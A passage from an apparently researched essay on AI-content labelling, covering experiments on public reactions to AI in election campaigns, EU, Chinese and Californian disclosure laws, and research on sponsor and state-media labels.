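The last group shows what people assume when nobody explains the purpose. If their judgement is a weighted average of the judgements about operations and deception, the weight on deception is (1.41 − 0.65) / 1.41, or 54%. Using outreach instead of operations gives 60%. People seem to react to "AI in campaigns" as if more than half of it were deceptive. This is close to the share in the news, where 64% of 3,333 American articles on AI in elections covered deceptive uses and only 9% covered operations or outreach. The true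 weight may be lower, because the texts about operations and outreach also praised the benefits of AI.

If a bare disclaimer prompts the same guess, a campaign that used AI to draft its emails would look 0.76 points worse than if voters knew what it had done, and one that forged a video would look 0.65 points better. This would also explain why the foundation's disclaimer hurt an ad that contained no AI.

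### Judging the party that used it

People can condemn a practice without thinking less of those who engage in it. The third study tested this on 4,451 people, in separate samples of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some read that candidates of one party were using AI to make videos showing their opponents in invented scenes, and the rest read nothing. The table shows how much reading the text changed their answers, on 7-point scales. The party estimates come from the appendix of Jungherr and colleagues.

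| Readers | Party accused | Agreement that AI is not how campaigns should act | Opinion of the accused party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Democratic | +0.56 | −0.03 |
| Democrats | Republican | +0.84 | −0.05 |
| Independents | Democratic | +0.50 | −0.09 |
| Independents | Republican | +0.62 | +0.11 |
| Republicans | Democratic | +0.54 | −0.19 |
| Republicans | Republican | +0.23 | +0.06 |

Every increase in the third column is significant. In the last column, only the Republicans' lower opinion of Democrats is significant (p = .023), and it is one significant result among twelve comparisons of party ratings. For the other comparisons, the researchers could rule out changes larger than about a third of a point.

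Partisan loyalty explains some of this. Supporters have a reason to excuse their own side, and both groups of partisans condemned the practice less when their own party was responsible. But loyalty can't explain why opponents didn't punish the accused party more. Democrats gave the Republican Party an average rating of 1.95 on a scale that starts at 1, so they had little room to go lower. Independents had more room to lower their ratings and no party to defend, and their opinions hardly changed either.

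Another explanation is that people already know a lot about the parties. Suppose a supporter's opinion of her party is the average of her ratings of fifty things she knows about it, and that average is 5.3. A forged video that she would rate 1 lowers it to (50 × 5.3 + 1) / 51, or about 5.2. If all she knew about a local candidate were one ad, which she rated 4, the same video would lower her opinion of him to 2.5. She condemns the forgery equally in both cases, but it changes her opinion of the candidate far more.

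This explanation would reconcile the study with the experiments that did find a penalty. Brennen's candidates were fictional, and the campaign outreach experiment asked about an unnamed organisation, so participants had little other information to judge them by. The explanation also fits the drop in Brennen's study for candidates from participants' own party, whom party loyalty should have protected.

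Many people may also have learned nothing new about the party. On average, independents rated the statement that most campaigns compete fairly only 2.99 out of 7. For someone who already expects parties to cheat, a forged video is weak evidence that this party is worse than the others.

Support for restricting the technology did change. In the second study, 38% of those who read about deception wanted an immediate halt to developing and using powerful AI systems, compared with 29% of those who read nothing. Support for stricter oversight of AI in elections was also 0.61 points higher among those who read about deception. In the third study, support for a halt rose by 12 points among Democrats who read about Republican deception and by 7 points among Democrats who read about deception by their own party, but it did not rise significantly among independents or Republicans.

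Intent therefore shaped how people judged the use of AI, but they directed much of their response at AI itself and little at the deployer. A party that deceives may gain votes, while the negative reaction affects everyone who uses AI. However, Jungherr and colleagues tested only a single short text and warn that repeated deception could still wear down trust.

### What the 2026 midterms add

The American midterm elections in November 2026 were the first in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-generated ads. By early October, Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, had counted almost 170 ads and $80 million in spending. Later that month, Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, put spending at $137 million and reported that over 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclaimer. The election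 was therefore mostly a test of undisclosed AI ads. Rafferty (2026) reported a poll in *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign*. The 43% can include only voters who later found out they had been fooled, or believe they did.

In June, the Trump-aligned group Citizens for Sanity announced one of the ads in Texas, according to FiftyPlusOne. It shows an AI likeness of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, wearing a dress and singing in praise of gender transitions for minors. Few viewers would mistake the song for a real recording, so the label "AI-generated" would tell them little. They need to know whether Talarico holds the view that the ad attributes to him.

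Talarico won, and after the vote Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, described him as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. His victory is weak evidence that the ads failed, because Republicans lost badly across the ballot and nobody knows how he would have done without the ads. They may have backfired, had no effect, or lost him too few votes to change the result.

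The penalty in the experiments should fall hardest on little-known candidates, who also seem to use AI more. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, ran AI detectors on the websites, emails and X posts of 12,977 candidates from 2023 to 2025. Challengers' campaigns produced significantly more detectable AI content than incumbents' did, and campaigns that used AI often didn't disclose it. Challengers may stay quiet because they expect to lose trust by admitting it, or because they have smaller budgets and less practice with the rules.

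An outside group can avoid most of this risk. Viewers in Brennen's study punished the candidate who made the attack, but the attacker in Texas was Citizens for Sanity, which wasn't on the ballot. Viewers who noticed a disclaimer and resented the forgery could not vote against the group, and the ad would hurt Talarico's opponent only if they connected him with the group.

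## What AI labelling laws require

The broad labelling laws that the EU, China and California have adopted since 2024 apply to honest and dishonest senders alike, unlike Michigan's election disclaimer. Under the EU's rules, for example, a company that generates a realistic video of a doctor recommending a flu vaccine has to label it, whether the doctor wrote the script or had no involvement.

### The EU's duties on providers and deployers

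Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides transparency duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has somebody else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, as a newspaper does when its editors draft articles with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these duties in detail. They are not binding, but the law firm Faegre Drinker expects national authorities to use them as their main reference (*EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*, 2026).

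Four of the duties concern messages and media:

| Duty | Who must act | What triggers it | What it makes visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot notice | Provider | The system talks directly with a person, unless it is obviously an AI | The person is dealing with an AI |
| Machine-readable mark | Provider | The system generates images, audio, video or text | AI origin, to software that reads the mark |
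| Deep fake label | Deployer | AI-made or altered media would falsely appear authentic or truthful | AI made or altered the media |
| Text label | Deployer | AI-written text informs the public on a matter of public interest, and nobody takes editorial responsibility for it | AI made or altered the text |

The chatbot that texts the pensioner needs a notice because it can respond to the pensioner's replies. If a receptionist reviews an AI's draft and sends it, no notice is needed, since the pensioner is then dealing with a person.

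The chatbot would probably also have to name the agency or the company. The Commission says AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings, must disclose the person they act for. Faegre Drinker adds that a generic name such as "assistant", or a line in the terms of service, will not be enough. But Article 50 mentions only the AI, so the duty to name someone rests on the Commission's interpretation, which the EU's Court of Justice could reject.

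The requirement to label deep fakes doesn't depend on motive. The Commission states that media can be a deep fake even if the deployer doesn't intend to deceive anybody. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* points out that this makes the legal term much broader than the everyday one. A realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff on the year's results is a deep fake, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower isn't, because nobody would take it for real. Evidently satirical or artistic works need only a discreet label that doesn't spoil them.

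The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A private person who forges a video and posts it on social media has no duty to label it, while the company with the cheerful avatar does. The provider of the forger's software must still add a machine-readable mark to the file, but Article 50 doesn't require a notice that viewers can see. Other laws may forbid the video.

The labelling duty can fall on someone other than the party that gains from the content. If a vaccine manufacturer orders an advertisement and leaves the production methods to an advertising agency, the agency is the deployer. The manufacturer has no duty under Article 50, even though it earns money from the advertisement.

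AI-written articles on politics, public health or consumer safety need a label unless a human has reviewed them and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility. According to the Commission, the reviewer must at least check the facts, so correcting the spelling is not enough. The exemption no longer applies if AI rewrites the article after the editor has approved it. Readers should be able to find out who is responsible, although the publisher may put the name in its website's terms and conditions.

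A public safety warning that AI writes and an official approves needs no label. But if a weather service's AI posts a storm warning without review, the service must label it, even though both warnings may be accurate and both senders want to protect the public.

### The code of practice and the delay that has ended

Article 50 requires machine-readable marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, concluded that no single technique can yet meet all four requirements. A voluntary code of practice therefore sets out two techniques for providers to combine. The first is metadata, which is information stored with a file, signed digitally so that others can detect tampering. The second is an invisible watermark in the content itself, which can remain after somebody removes the metadata.

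Providers who sign the code also have to offer detection tools, generally for free, and make watermark detection work across companies by 2 February 2027. Deployers who sign the code put a visible label, such as the Commission's standard icon, where people first see the content, or use a spoken notice for audio.

The Code of Practice appeared on 10 June 2026, and the European Commission found it adequate on 8 July, according to *European Commission confirms the Code of Practice as an appropriate instrument*, a note by the law firm Morais Leitão. Signing the code does not prove that a company complies with the law. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance another way and may face more requests for information, according to the Commission's Q&A, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

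The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed only one part of Article 50. It gave providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 four more months to add machine-readable marks. That period ended on 2 December, so all of Article 50 now applies. The regulation also delayed the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Nobody has to label images, audio or video generated before 2 August 2026.

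### China and California

China's measures on labelling AI-generated content, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued in March 2025, took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies that offer AI generation must add a visible or audible label to content that could confuse the public. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata that gives the company's name or code and a number for the item. Users who post AI content must declare it, including private users, whom the EU's rules don't cover.

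Platforms check uploads and choose among three notices. If a platform finds the hidden label, it marks the content as AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the user declares AI use, it marks the content as possibly AI-generated. If neither exists but the platform detects traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI-generated. The notices differ in how certain the platform is that AI was used, and none concerns whether the post is true. Lin and Zhang's red notice, which raised belief in false health posts, was worded similarly to the notices that platforms now use.

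If a user asks, the company may also supply a file without the visible label. It must first make clear that the user is responsible for labelling, and it must keep records for at least six months. Motive matters mainly in the measures' ban on maliciously removing, forging or hiding labels.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text, and applies only to providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users. An amendment signed in October 2025 delayed its start from January 2026 to 2 August 2026, when Article 50 also took effect. Providers must mark each file with hidden data that identify the company, the system and its version, and the time of creation. They must also supply a free tool that reads the data.

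Providers must also offer a visible label, but the user decides whether to include it. A campaign that generates an attack video can therefore leave it off without breaking this law, and viewers would see no disclosure. A journalist who ran the file through the detection tool could still learn which system made it and when, but not who requested it.

The amendment extends the law beyond AI companies. From 2027 large platforms must let users see the hidden data, and from 2028 makers of cameras and phones must give buyers the option of adding such data to real recordings. A photograph could then carry evidence of its origin, so viewers would not have to rely on the absence of an AI label to judge that a picture is real.

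### Rules that depend on deception

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, applies much more narrowly. It forbids using a bot online with the intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only when the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability.

Suppose a chatbot on a website poses as a nurse and recommends the flu vaccine. The EU's notice and the bot law would treat these cases differently:

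| Who is behind the "nurse" | EU notice | California's bot law |
|---|---|---|
| Public health agency, truthful | Required | Doesn't apply, as there is no sale or vote |
| Manufacturer, truthful about the vaccine | Required | Probably doesn't apply |
| Manufacturer, hides a known side effect | Required | Applies |
| Manufacturer's human employee, hides a known side effect | Not required | Doesn't apply |

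The bot law distinguishes manufacturers that lie from those that don't, which the EU's notice can't do. But the bot law applies only to bots, so a human who tells the same lie falls under ordinary consumer law.

Many US state laws on deceptive election media also depend on the maker's intent. In 2019, Texas made it a crime to make a deepfake video and publish it within 30 days of an election with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. Florida requires a disclaimer when generated content appears to show a real person doing something that did not happen and the maker intends to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue. The disclaimer mentions only generative AI, but viewers who know the law could infer that the advertiser meant harm.

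Laws against deceptive media require officials to decide what counts as deceptive, which can conflict with free speech. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election media after the maker of a parody video about Kamala Harris sued. If a rule covers all AI video, officials don't have to judge whether a parody misleads people, but the rule still burdens parody.

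Twitter's 2020 policy on synthetic and manipulated media shows how a company can weigh technique, deception and harm together. Staff asked three things about a post:

- Had somebody significantly altered or fabricated the media?
- Had the user shared it in a deceptive way?
- Was it likely to affect public safety or cause serious harm?

If a post met every condition, Twitter was very likely to remove it. If it met only some, Twitter could add a label. Staff looked at the accompanying text, the metadata and the user's profile to judge whether the sharing was deceptive. The same fabricated picture could therefore stay up if its caption explained that it was fake, but be removed if the caption presented it as news.

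Twitter first applied the label in March 2020, to a clip of Joe Biden posted by Dan Scavino, the White House social media director. The clip had been edited to cut Biden's sentence short, so that he seemed to call for Donald Trump's re-election. This took only editing software, so an AI labelling law would not have covered the clip.

The EU's Digital Services Act also lists prominent markings among the measures that very large platforms can take against media that falsely appear authentic. The Commission notes that this covers content made with any tool, not only AI. The rule would cover the Biden clip if the platform chose that measure, but it depends on how the content looks to viewers, not on what the uploader wanted.

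### The "wrong variable" argument

The case against AI labels as a way of protecting trust has three premises:

1. AI labels exist to protect people's trust in what they read, see and hear.
2. Whether people trust a message depends on what they think the sender wants.
3. An AI label gives no information about what the sender wants.

If all three are true, the labels miss their target, and lawmakers should require a different disclosure.

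The Commission lists trust among the aims of Article 50, along with reducing impersonation, fraud and manipulation. But it also wants people to calibrate their trust, which means trusting reliable things more and unreliable things less. A label that makes people doubt a forged photograph of an arrest serves that aim, even though it lowers trust. Several of the experiments on headlines and pictures instead found that labels made people doubt true and false claims equally, which doesn't help them calibrate.

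If the aim is well-placed trust, the second premise has to establish what readers should base their trust on, more than what they do base it on. The sender's intent is only part of what they should consider. An honest health agency can publish a wrong dose because of a software error, so a reader would be right to check the figure however good the agency's intentions were.

The second premise is only partly true, even as a description of readers. As it predicts, customers forgave a service bot when the company shared its savings. But readers mostly doubted the reliability of labelled headlines, and campaign chatbots still lost goodwill when people knew that the aim was to inform. If trust depends partly on intent and partly on the machine, we can conclude only that the labels leave out something important.

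The third premise is accurate about what the labels contain. Article 50 also covers systems that read people's emotions. Deployers must tell people that such a system is operating, but the Commission states explicitly that they need not say what it is for.

Readers who know when the law requires a label can still learn something about intent from it. Because the EU exempts reviewed text, an AI label on an article about flu suggests that nobody responsible checked the facts. This tells readers about the publisher's care, one of the four parts of intent. Readers without guidance assumed much the same in Altay and Gilardi's experiment. The label is weaker evidence if cautious publishers also label articles that their editors have checked. A label on a deep fake doesn't suggest that nobody checked it, because review doesn't exempt deep fakes.

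Labels also carry some information because honest and dishonest people use them at different rates. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 AI videos, 100 of them made to deceive. If honest makers label 80% of their videos and deceivers label 20%, 740 videos are labelled, of which 20, or 2.7%, are deceptive. Of the 260 unlabelled videos, 80, or 31%, are deceptive.

Whether a label is a sign of deception depends on how many real videos there are. If there are 9,000, all harmless, 0.9% of unlabelled videos are deceptive, and a labelled video is about three times as likely to be deceptive. If there are only 1,000, 6.3% of unlabelled videos are deceptive, and a labelled video is less likely to be deceptive than an unlabelled one. With these invented numbers, labelled videos become the safer ones when AI videos exceed about 27% of uploads. A viewer who learned to distrust labelled videos when AI was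 rare would then be suspicious of the safer videos.

### Aims that don't depend on trust

One reason to label AI content, even if labels never change readers' opinions, is to record its provenance, or where it came from. An investigator who finds a forged recording of a bank manager can use hidden data in the file to identify the system that produced it, then ask the system's provider for records. A visible statement of the forger's purpose would not help, since a fraudster would lie.

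Marks also help researchers and platforms. Researchers measuring AI use by American candidates had to rely on detectors, which estimate from the content whether AI made it. Reliable marks would let researchers count AI images directly, compare elections and check whether platforms label what they should. Readers wouldn't need to see the marks, so using them this way wouldn't cause an AI penalty.

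People may also have a right to know that they are talking to a machine, whatever they do with the information. A lonely pensioner who chats with the vaccine agency's bot every week could reasonably object if they learned after a year that "Carol" was software, even if all of Carol's advice was good. The Commission connects transparency with autonomy and human dignity, and experiments on persuasion can't refute that justification. This justification is stronger for telling people that they are talking to a machine than for labelling a stock picture of a clinic, where nobody has mistaken software for a companion.

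Defenders of AI labels can add that a rule about intent would be hard to enforce. Under California's bot law, a prosecutor has to prove that someone used a bot intending to mislead people about its identity and to deceive them about the content. Companies rarely write such aims down, and the people who order, design and run a chatbot may want different things. Requiring every sender to declare an aim wouldn't solve this, because a vaccine manufacturer could truthfully write "to inform the public about vaccination" and leave out its sales target. Some facts about the sender, such as who paid, are easier to verify than its aims.

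Other laws also deal with deception. The Commission stresses that complying with Article 50 doesn't make content lawful. If the vaccine manufacturer's video exaggerates how well the vaccine works, the company can still face action for misleading advertising, with or without an AI label. But the pensioner deciding whether to believe the video sees only the label, which shows that AI was used but not whether the claims are exaggerated.

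Technique has the advantage that software can often check it. A valid watermark is good evidence that AI made a picture, but a missing one proves little, because the maker may have removed it or used a system that never added one. Text is harder to check because ordinary text can't carry metadata through copying and pasting, and Faegre Drinker describes robust marking for text as limited.

It can also be unclear how much AI use is enough to require a label. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) uses group photographs processed so that everyone is smiling with their eyes open to discuss where legitimate processing ends and manipulation begins. The Commission treats colour correction and the removal of a passer-by as minor, but substantial changes to the background of a news photograph can make it a deep fake. Whether a change is substantial depends on what viewers would take the picture to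 show, which watermark detection software can't determine.

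## Labels that name the sponsor, the purpose or the person responsible

Platforms and advertisers were disclosing who was behind a message long before lawmakers turned their attention to AI, so researchers have had time to test whether people notice such labels, understand them and change their minds because of them.

### News from government-controlled media

In 2018 YouTube began putting a notice on videos from government-funded outlets. For RT, a Russian state broadcaster, it read "RT is funded in whole or in part by the Russian government". Unlike an AI label, the notice identifies the organisation behind a video and gives no information about how it was made.

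Nassetta and Gross (2020), in *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation*, tested the notice on two samples of Americans, 580 in April 2020 and 1,275 in July. Some participants watched an RT video about Russian election interference without the notice, and some watched it with YouTube's notice below the video. Others saw the same words on the screen for ten seconds before and after the video. A control group watched a film about birdwatching.

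In April, when YouTube's notice was light grey, 36% of people who saw it knew that RT was state-funded, no more than among people who saw no notice. By July, YouTube had made the notice blue, and 51% of people who saw it knew, 10 percentage points more than among those who didn't see it. 64% knew when the words were on the screen.

The July video accused leading American media of inventing stories about Russian interference. Without a notice, it lowered trust in outlets such as CNN by 5% compared with the birdwatching film. When the notice filled part of the video itself, trust was about the same as after the birdwatching film. YouTube's own notice gave a result in between (p = .08). But these tests compare each group with people who saw the birdwatching film, not with people who saw the July video unlabelled, so they are weaker evidence that the notice made the difference.

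*State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* (Betzer, Booth and colleagues, 2025) tested a smaller label, the grey tag that Twitter, now X, placed under the names of state outlets. The tag had no effect on how accurate people thought the tweets were. In May 2022, 2,555 Americans each rated 16 tweets, six of which appeared to come from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper whose name doesn't suggest China. Three groups saw Global Times tagged, one group with "China state-affiliated media", one with "Serbia state-affiliated media" and one with just "State-affiliated media". A fourth group saw a blue "false information" label on false tweets, and a fifth saw no labels.

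On a 4-point scale, people rated the accuracy of the false Global Times claims 1.92 without a tag and 1.96 with one. The interval for the tags' effect rules out a reduction of more than 0.03 points. The tags didn't lower trust in Global Times either. The fact-check label lowered the accuracy rating to 1.73.

Most people seem to have overlooked the tags. Between 15% and 31% correctly recalled seeing one, compared with 52% for the fact-check label. A more visible tag might work better, but some readers also misunderstand the term "state-affiliated media". A third of participants had at least moderate trust in such media, perhaps because they were thinking of broadcasters like the BBC. Among these participants, the China and Serbia tags raised belief in the false claims by about 0.12 points. Betzer and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so the result needs to be replicated.

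Readers who notice a state label seem to react to which state it names. Moravec, Collis and Wolczynski (2024), in *Countering State-Controlled Media Propaganda Through Labeling*, combined two experiments with data on real Facebook pages. The labels reduced engagement when users noticed them and disliked the country, as with Russia and China, but might increase it for a country that people like, such as Canada. Readers who judge reports by their dislike of a country will also doubt its accurate ones.

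Platforms also have to decide which outlets get the label. *Labeling State-Controlled Media On Facebook* (Gleicher, 2020) describes the label that Facebook introduced in June 2020 and later extended to Instagram and advertisements. The company has to judge whether a government controls an outlet's editors, since a government can fund an outlet without controlling it. Twitter handled this badly in April 2023, when it labelled the American public broadcaster NPR "state-affiliated" and then dropped all such labels.

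Enforcement is difficult too. *Facebook Failing to Label Posts Containing Russian Propaganda About Ukraine* (Ahmed, 2022) reports that Facebook left 91% of such posts unlabelled. The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Ahmed runs. It is plausible, because labelling an outlet's own page is much easier than tracking its articles wherever other people post them.

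### Sponsored articles and posts

Advertisers often pay for articles, videos and blog posts that look like ordinary content, and many countries require a disclosure. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020) combined the results of 61 papers and expressed each effect as a correlation, where 0 means the disclosure made no difference.

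| Outcome | Correlation with disclosure |
|---|---|
| Understanding that the content aims to persuade | +0.257 |
| Recognising the content as advertising | +0.255 |
| Resistance, such as scepticism | +0.110 |
| Opinion of the brand | −0.108 |
| Credibility | −0.132 |
| Intention to buy or act | −0.023 (not significant) |

Assuming that half of the participants saw a disclosure, it raised understanding by about 0.53 standard deviations (r = 0.257) and lowered opinion of the brand by about 0.22 (r = −0.108). Disclosure therefore changed what people understood more than what they thought of the brand, and it hardly changed what they planned to do.

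The first two rows cover two kinds of persuasion knowledge: recognising an advertisement and understanding that it aims to persuade. Someone can recognise an article as an advertisement without thinking about what the advertiser wants. In Eisend and colleagues' statistical model, understanding the aim to persuade went with a clearly lower opinion of the brand (a total effect of −0.326), whereas recognition was almost unrelated to it (−0.023, p = .545). This supports the "wrong variable" argument, since an AI label also lets people recognise a type of content without telling them its aim. However, the model rests on correlations between people's answers, and people who already dislike a brand may be quicker to think it is trying to persuade them.

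People understand a message's persuasive aim better when the disclosure states it. Disclosures that mentioned persuasive intent had a correlation of 0.449 with understanding, compared with 0.203 for other disclosures (roughly 1.0 and 0.4 standard deviations). The size of the advantage is uncertain because only six of the 63 estimates came from disclosures that mentioned intent. Those disclosures did not lower opinions of the brand significantly more than the others did.

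Sponsors have little reason to choose the clearest words. The watchdog group Truth in Advertising describes an experiment on 800 Americans in which the wordings ranged from "partner content" to "paid advertisement". *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising* (2016), a review of 21 studies, found that few people are aware of the disclosures they are shown. Disclosure also helps children and teenagers less than adults. Its correlation with recognizing advertising was 0.30 among adults and 0.02 among minors.

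Readers don't react much to the exact form of a sponsor's payment. *Effects of Different Sponsorship Disclosure Message Types on Consumers’ Trust and Attitudes* reports an experiment on online reviews whose writers disclosed a free product, a payment, a sales commission or only that the review was sponsored. The type of gain had no systematic effect on trust. People seemed to accept a review that disclosed a free product as readily as one with no disclosure, although a free product can also influence a reviewer.

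### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Disclosure can also change how the person disclosing behaves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) demonstrated this in a classic experiment, reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Estimators saw jars of coins briefly from a distance, guessed their value, and were paid more for more accurate guesses. Advisers who had examined the jars up close sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed high, and only some of their estimators were told this.

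| Adviser earns more when the estimator is | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | about $16.50 | about $14 |
| Too high, and the estimator doesn't know | about $20 | about $17 |
| Too high, and the estimator knows | about $24 | about $18 |

The conflict of interest raised the advisers' suggestions by nearly $4, and disclosing it raised them by another $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict guessed about $6 below the advice, while those who didn't guessed about $3 below it. This extra discount was smaller than the $4 increase from disclosure, so the estimators who knew about the conflict guessed higher than those who didn't.

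Cain and colleagues give two reasons why advisers exaggerate after a disclosure. Advisers expect listeners to discount their advice and exaggerate to make up for it, and they feel entitled to exaggerate once they have given a warning, which psychologists call moral licensing. The same team examined both mechanisms further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who trusted advice less after a disclosure could still feel more pressure to follow it, for example because refusing would look like an accusation.

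Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that those experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Doctors with a conflict of interest may sincerely believe their biased advice, so patients have no obvious lie to correct for. Competition may protect people better than disclosure. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, another experiment with coin jars, Deck and Tracy studied advisers who had a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

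The people who write a chatbot's instructions can feel entitled to exaggerate, even though the chatbot can't. One change to those instructions affects every user at once. But an inspector can read the instructions, unlike a human adviser's thoughts.

### Sponsor, cost and targeting on political advertisements

The EU already requires political advertising to carry a disclosure about the deployer, under Regulation (EU) 2024/900, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025. The regulation covers advertising by or for political actors, and any advertising designed to influence an election, a referendum or legislation.

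Every political advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as political and names the sponsor and, where relevant, whoever ultimately controls the sponsor. The label must also identify the vote or law the advertisement concerns and show whether the sponsor targeted particular groups. It directs readers to a longer notice that states how much was spent, whether the money is public or private, and whether it comes from inside or outside the EU. Sponsors must supply accurate information, publishers must check that it is complete, and either can face fines of up to 6% of annual income or turnover.

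The regulation also limits online targeting to personal data that people themselves provided and explicitly agreed to have used for political advertising. Advertisers must disclose whether an AI system helped choose who sees the advertisement. The regulation doesn't require them to disclose that AI wrote the text or made the pictures, because the AI Act covers that. A party that pays to promote a deepfake would therefore need one label for the sponsor and another for the use of AI.

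Google responded by announcing in November 2024 that it would stop selling political advertising in the EU before the rules took effect. Meta announced the same in July 2025 and included advertising on social issues. Both said the rules created legal uncertainty and set requirements that were too hard to meet.

As a result, many Europeans never saw the new labels on the platforms where they would have been most useful. Parties can still post for free, with no price to disclose. Small parties and charities that depended on cheap online advertising lost a way to reach people, while well-known politicians kept their large followings. The law's information requirements may be reasonable, but they make platforms responsible for complicated checks on ads that bring in little of their revenue. A notice with fewer facts, each from a source the platform can look up, would give platforms less reason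 to withdraw.

### AI notices with more detail

News organisations have tried adding the purpose and the human role to their AI labels. The largest tests appear in Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, by an American organisation that trains journalists. In the first of its experiments, 3,995 Americans read a story from an invented news outlet. Their versions differed in one of these ways:

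- no notice
- a notice that the outlet had not used AI
- a notice that it had used AI
- the same notice with an explanation of how
- the how, plus a sentence about human review
- the how and the review, plus the reason for using AI

Confidence in the outlet rose as the AI notices gave more information, but it was highest among people who saw no notice or read that the outlet hadn't used AI. Stating the reason and the human check therefore reduced the AI penalty without removing it. This also counts against the pathway claim, though readers may not be convinced by an outlet's own account of its reasons. Each notice included everything in the one before it, so the experiment can't show the effect of the reason alone.

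The extra detail mostly raised confidence among readers who already trusted the news. Those who distrusted it had the same low confidence whatever the notice contained. This suggests that a fuller label may not win over sceptics, who have to take the publisher's word for everything in it.

The second experiment, with 2,008 people, used real articles from Swiss Info and USA TODAY. The notices on these articles described AI-made summaries or translations and linked to the outlet's AI policy. Trust did not fall significantly, which could be because of the familiar names, the policy link or the harmless uses of AI. In a separate survey of readers who had seen notices on real stories from ten newsrooms, 42% said they trusted the story less and 30% said they trusted it more. Readers chose whether to answer, so the survey probably attracted people with strong views about AI.

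Smaller experiments have found that more detailed notices can do harm. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, recruited 40 people and excluded six who missed or skipped a notice despite instructions to read it. The rest first read four articles without a notice, then eight with either one-line or detailed notices. When asked whether they would subscribe to the outlet, they said yes 50% of the time without a notice, 44% with the one-line notices and 28% with the detailed ones.

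Those last two figures are 14 of 32 answers and 10 of 36, and chance could easily produce that gap even if every answer came from a different person. Trust in lifestyle articles was significantly lower with the detailed notice than with no notice (9.2 against 9.9 out of 15), but trust in political articles was unchanged. The study is too small to show that detailed notices reduce trust in general.

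On articles written mostly by AI, the detailed notice described the tool as "responsible for drafting substantial portions of the content". It said that human editors had reviewed the article and gave an email address for reporting errors, but it didn't name an editor or explain why AI was used. Readers learned more about the tool than about the deployer. Even so, 22 of the 34 participants preferred the detailed version.

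Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *See, trust, and interact*, also added technical detail to AI labels. They showed 60 high school students in Henan, China, replies from AI accounts and news posts with AI images. A simple "AI social bots" label on the accounts increased the students' trust in them and willingness to interact. A longer label, which added that a large language model powered the replies, had no significant benefit over no label. On the news posts, a label explaining that the AI had learned from many images and urging caution reduced willingness to share. These results are tentative because each group had only about 20 students. The labels gave facts about the software, so the study can't show how students would react to the name of whoever ran the accounts.

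### A trusted name on the same model

Putting the operator's name on a chatbot may change people's trust more than any notice does. Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025), in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, surveyed 526 students and employees at a German university that offers its own chatbot. The university had put its logo and colours on the interface, but the default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also powered ChatGPT at the time. These are the average ratings, from 1 to 5, of the 116 people who used both regularly:

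| | University chatbot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 |
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 |
| False answers noticed | 3.23 | 3.85 |

Users had some reason to worry less about privacy with the university's chatbot, because the university kept their chats out of model training and processed them within the EU. But they had no good reason for their impression that it was more accurate. On 50 questions that invite common misconceptions, the university's chatbot gave 25 false answers and ChatGPT gave 19, a difference that could be chance.

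The name may not explain the difference in trust. The university's chatbot also lacked ChatGPT's permanent warning about mistakes, people used it more for work, and the study did not assign people to systems at random. Among people who used only one of the two, the difference in trust was not significant. People who trusted the university more also trusted ChatGPT more, and the link was no stronger for the university's own chatbot.

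Still, the survey illustrates a risk of labels about the deployer. A respected name is useful evidence about the deployer's honesty and what it stands to gain, but poor evidence about the chatbot's accuracy when someone else built the model. Readers who treat the name as a guarantee of both will trust the chatbot's facts too much.

### What a notice could contain

A notice could state five facts about the deployer. For each, it matters whether an outsider can check it, how a dishonest deployer would get around it, and whether readers use it.

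| Fact | Can an outsider check it? | Likely evasion | Do readers use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Yes, in company and charity registers | A front organisation | Yes, if they know the name |
| Who paid | Yes, with access to accounts | Paying through an intermediary | Yes, if they notice it |
| The stated aim | Hardly | A vague aim, such as "to inform" | Yes, strongly |
| Who gains | Direct payments, yes; votes or influence, hardly | Admitting a small gain and omitting a large one | Yes, but too little |
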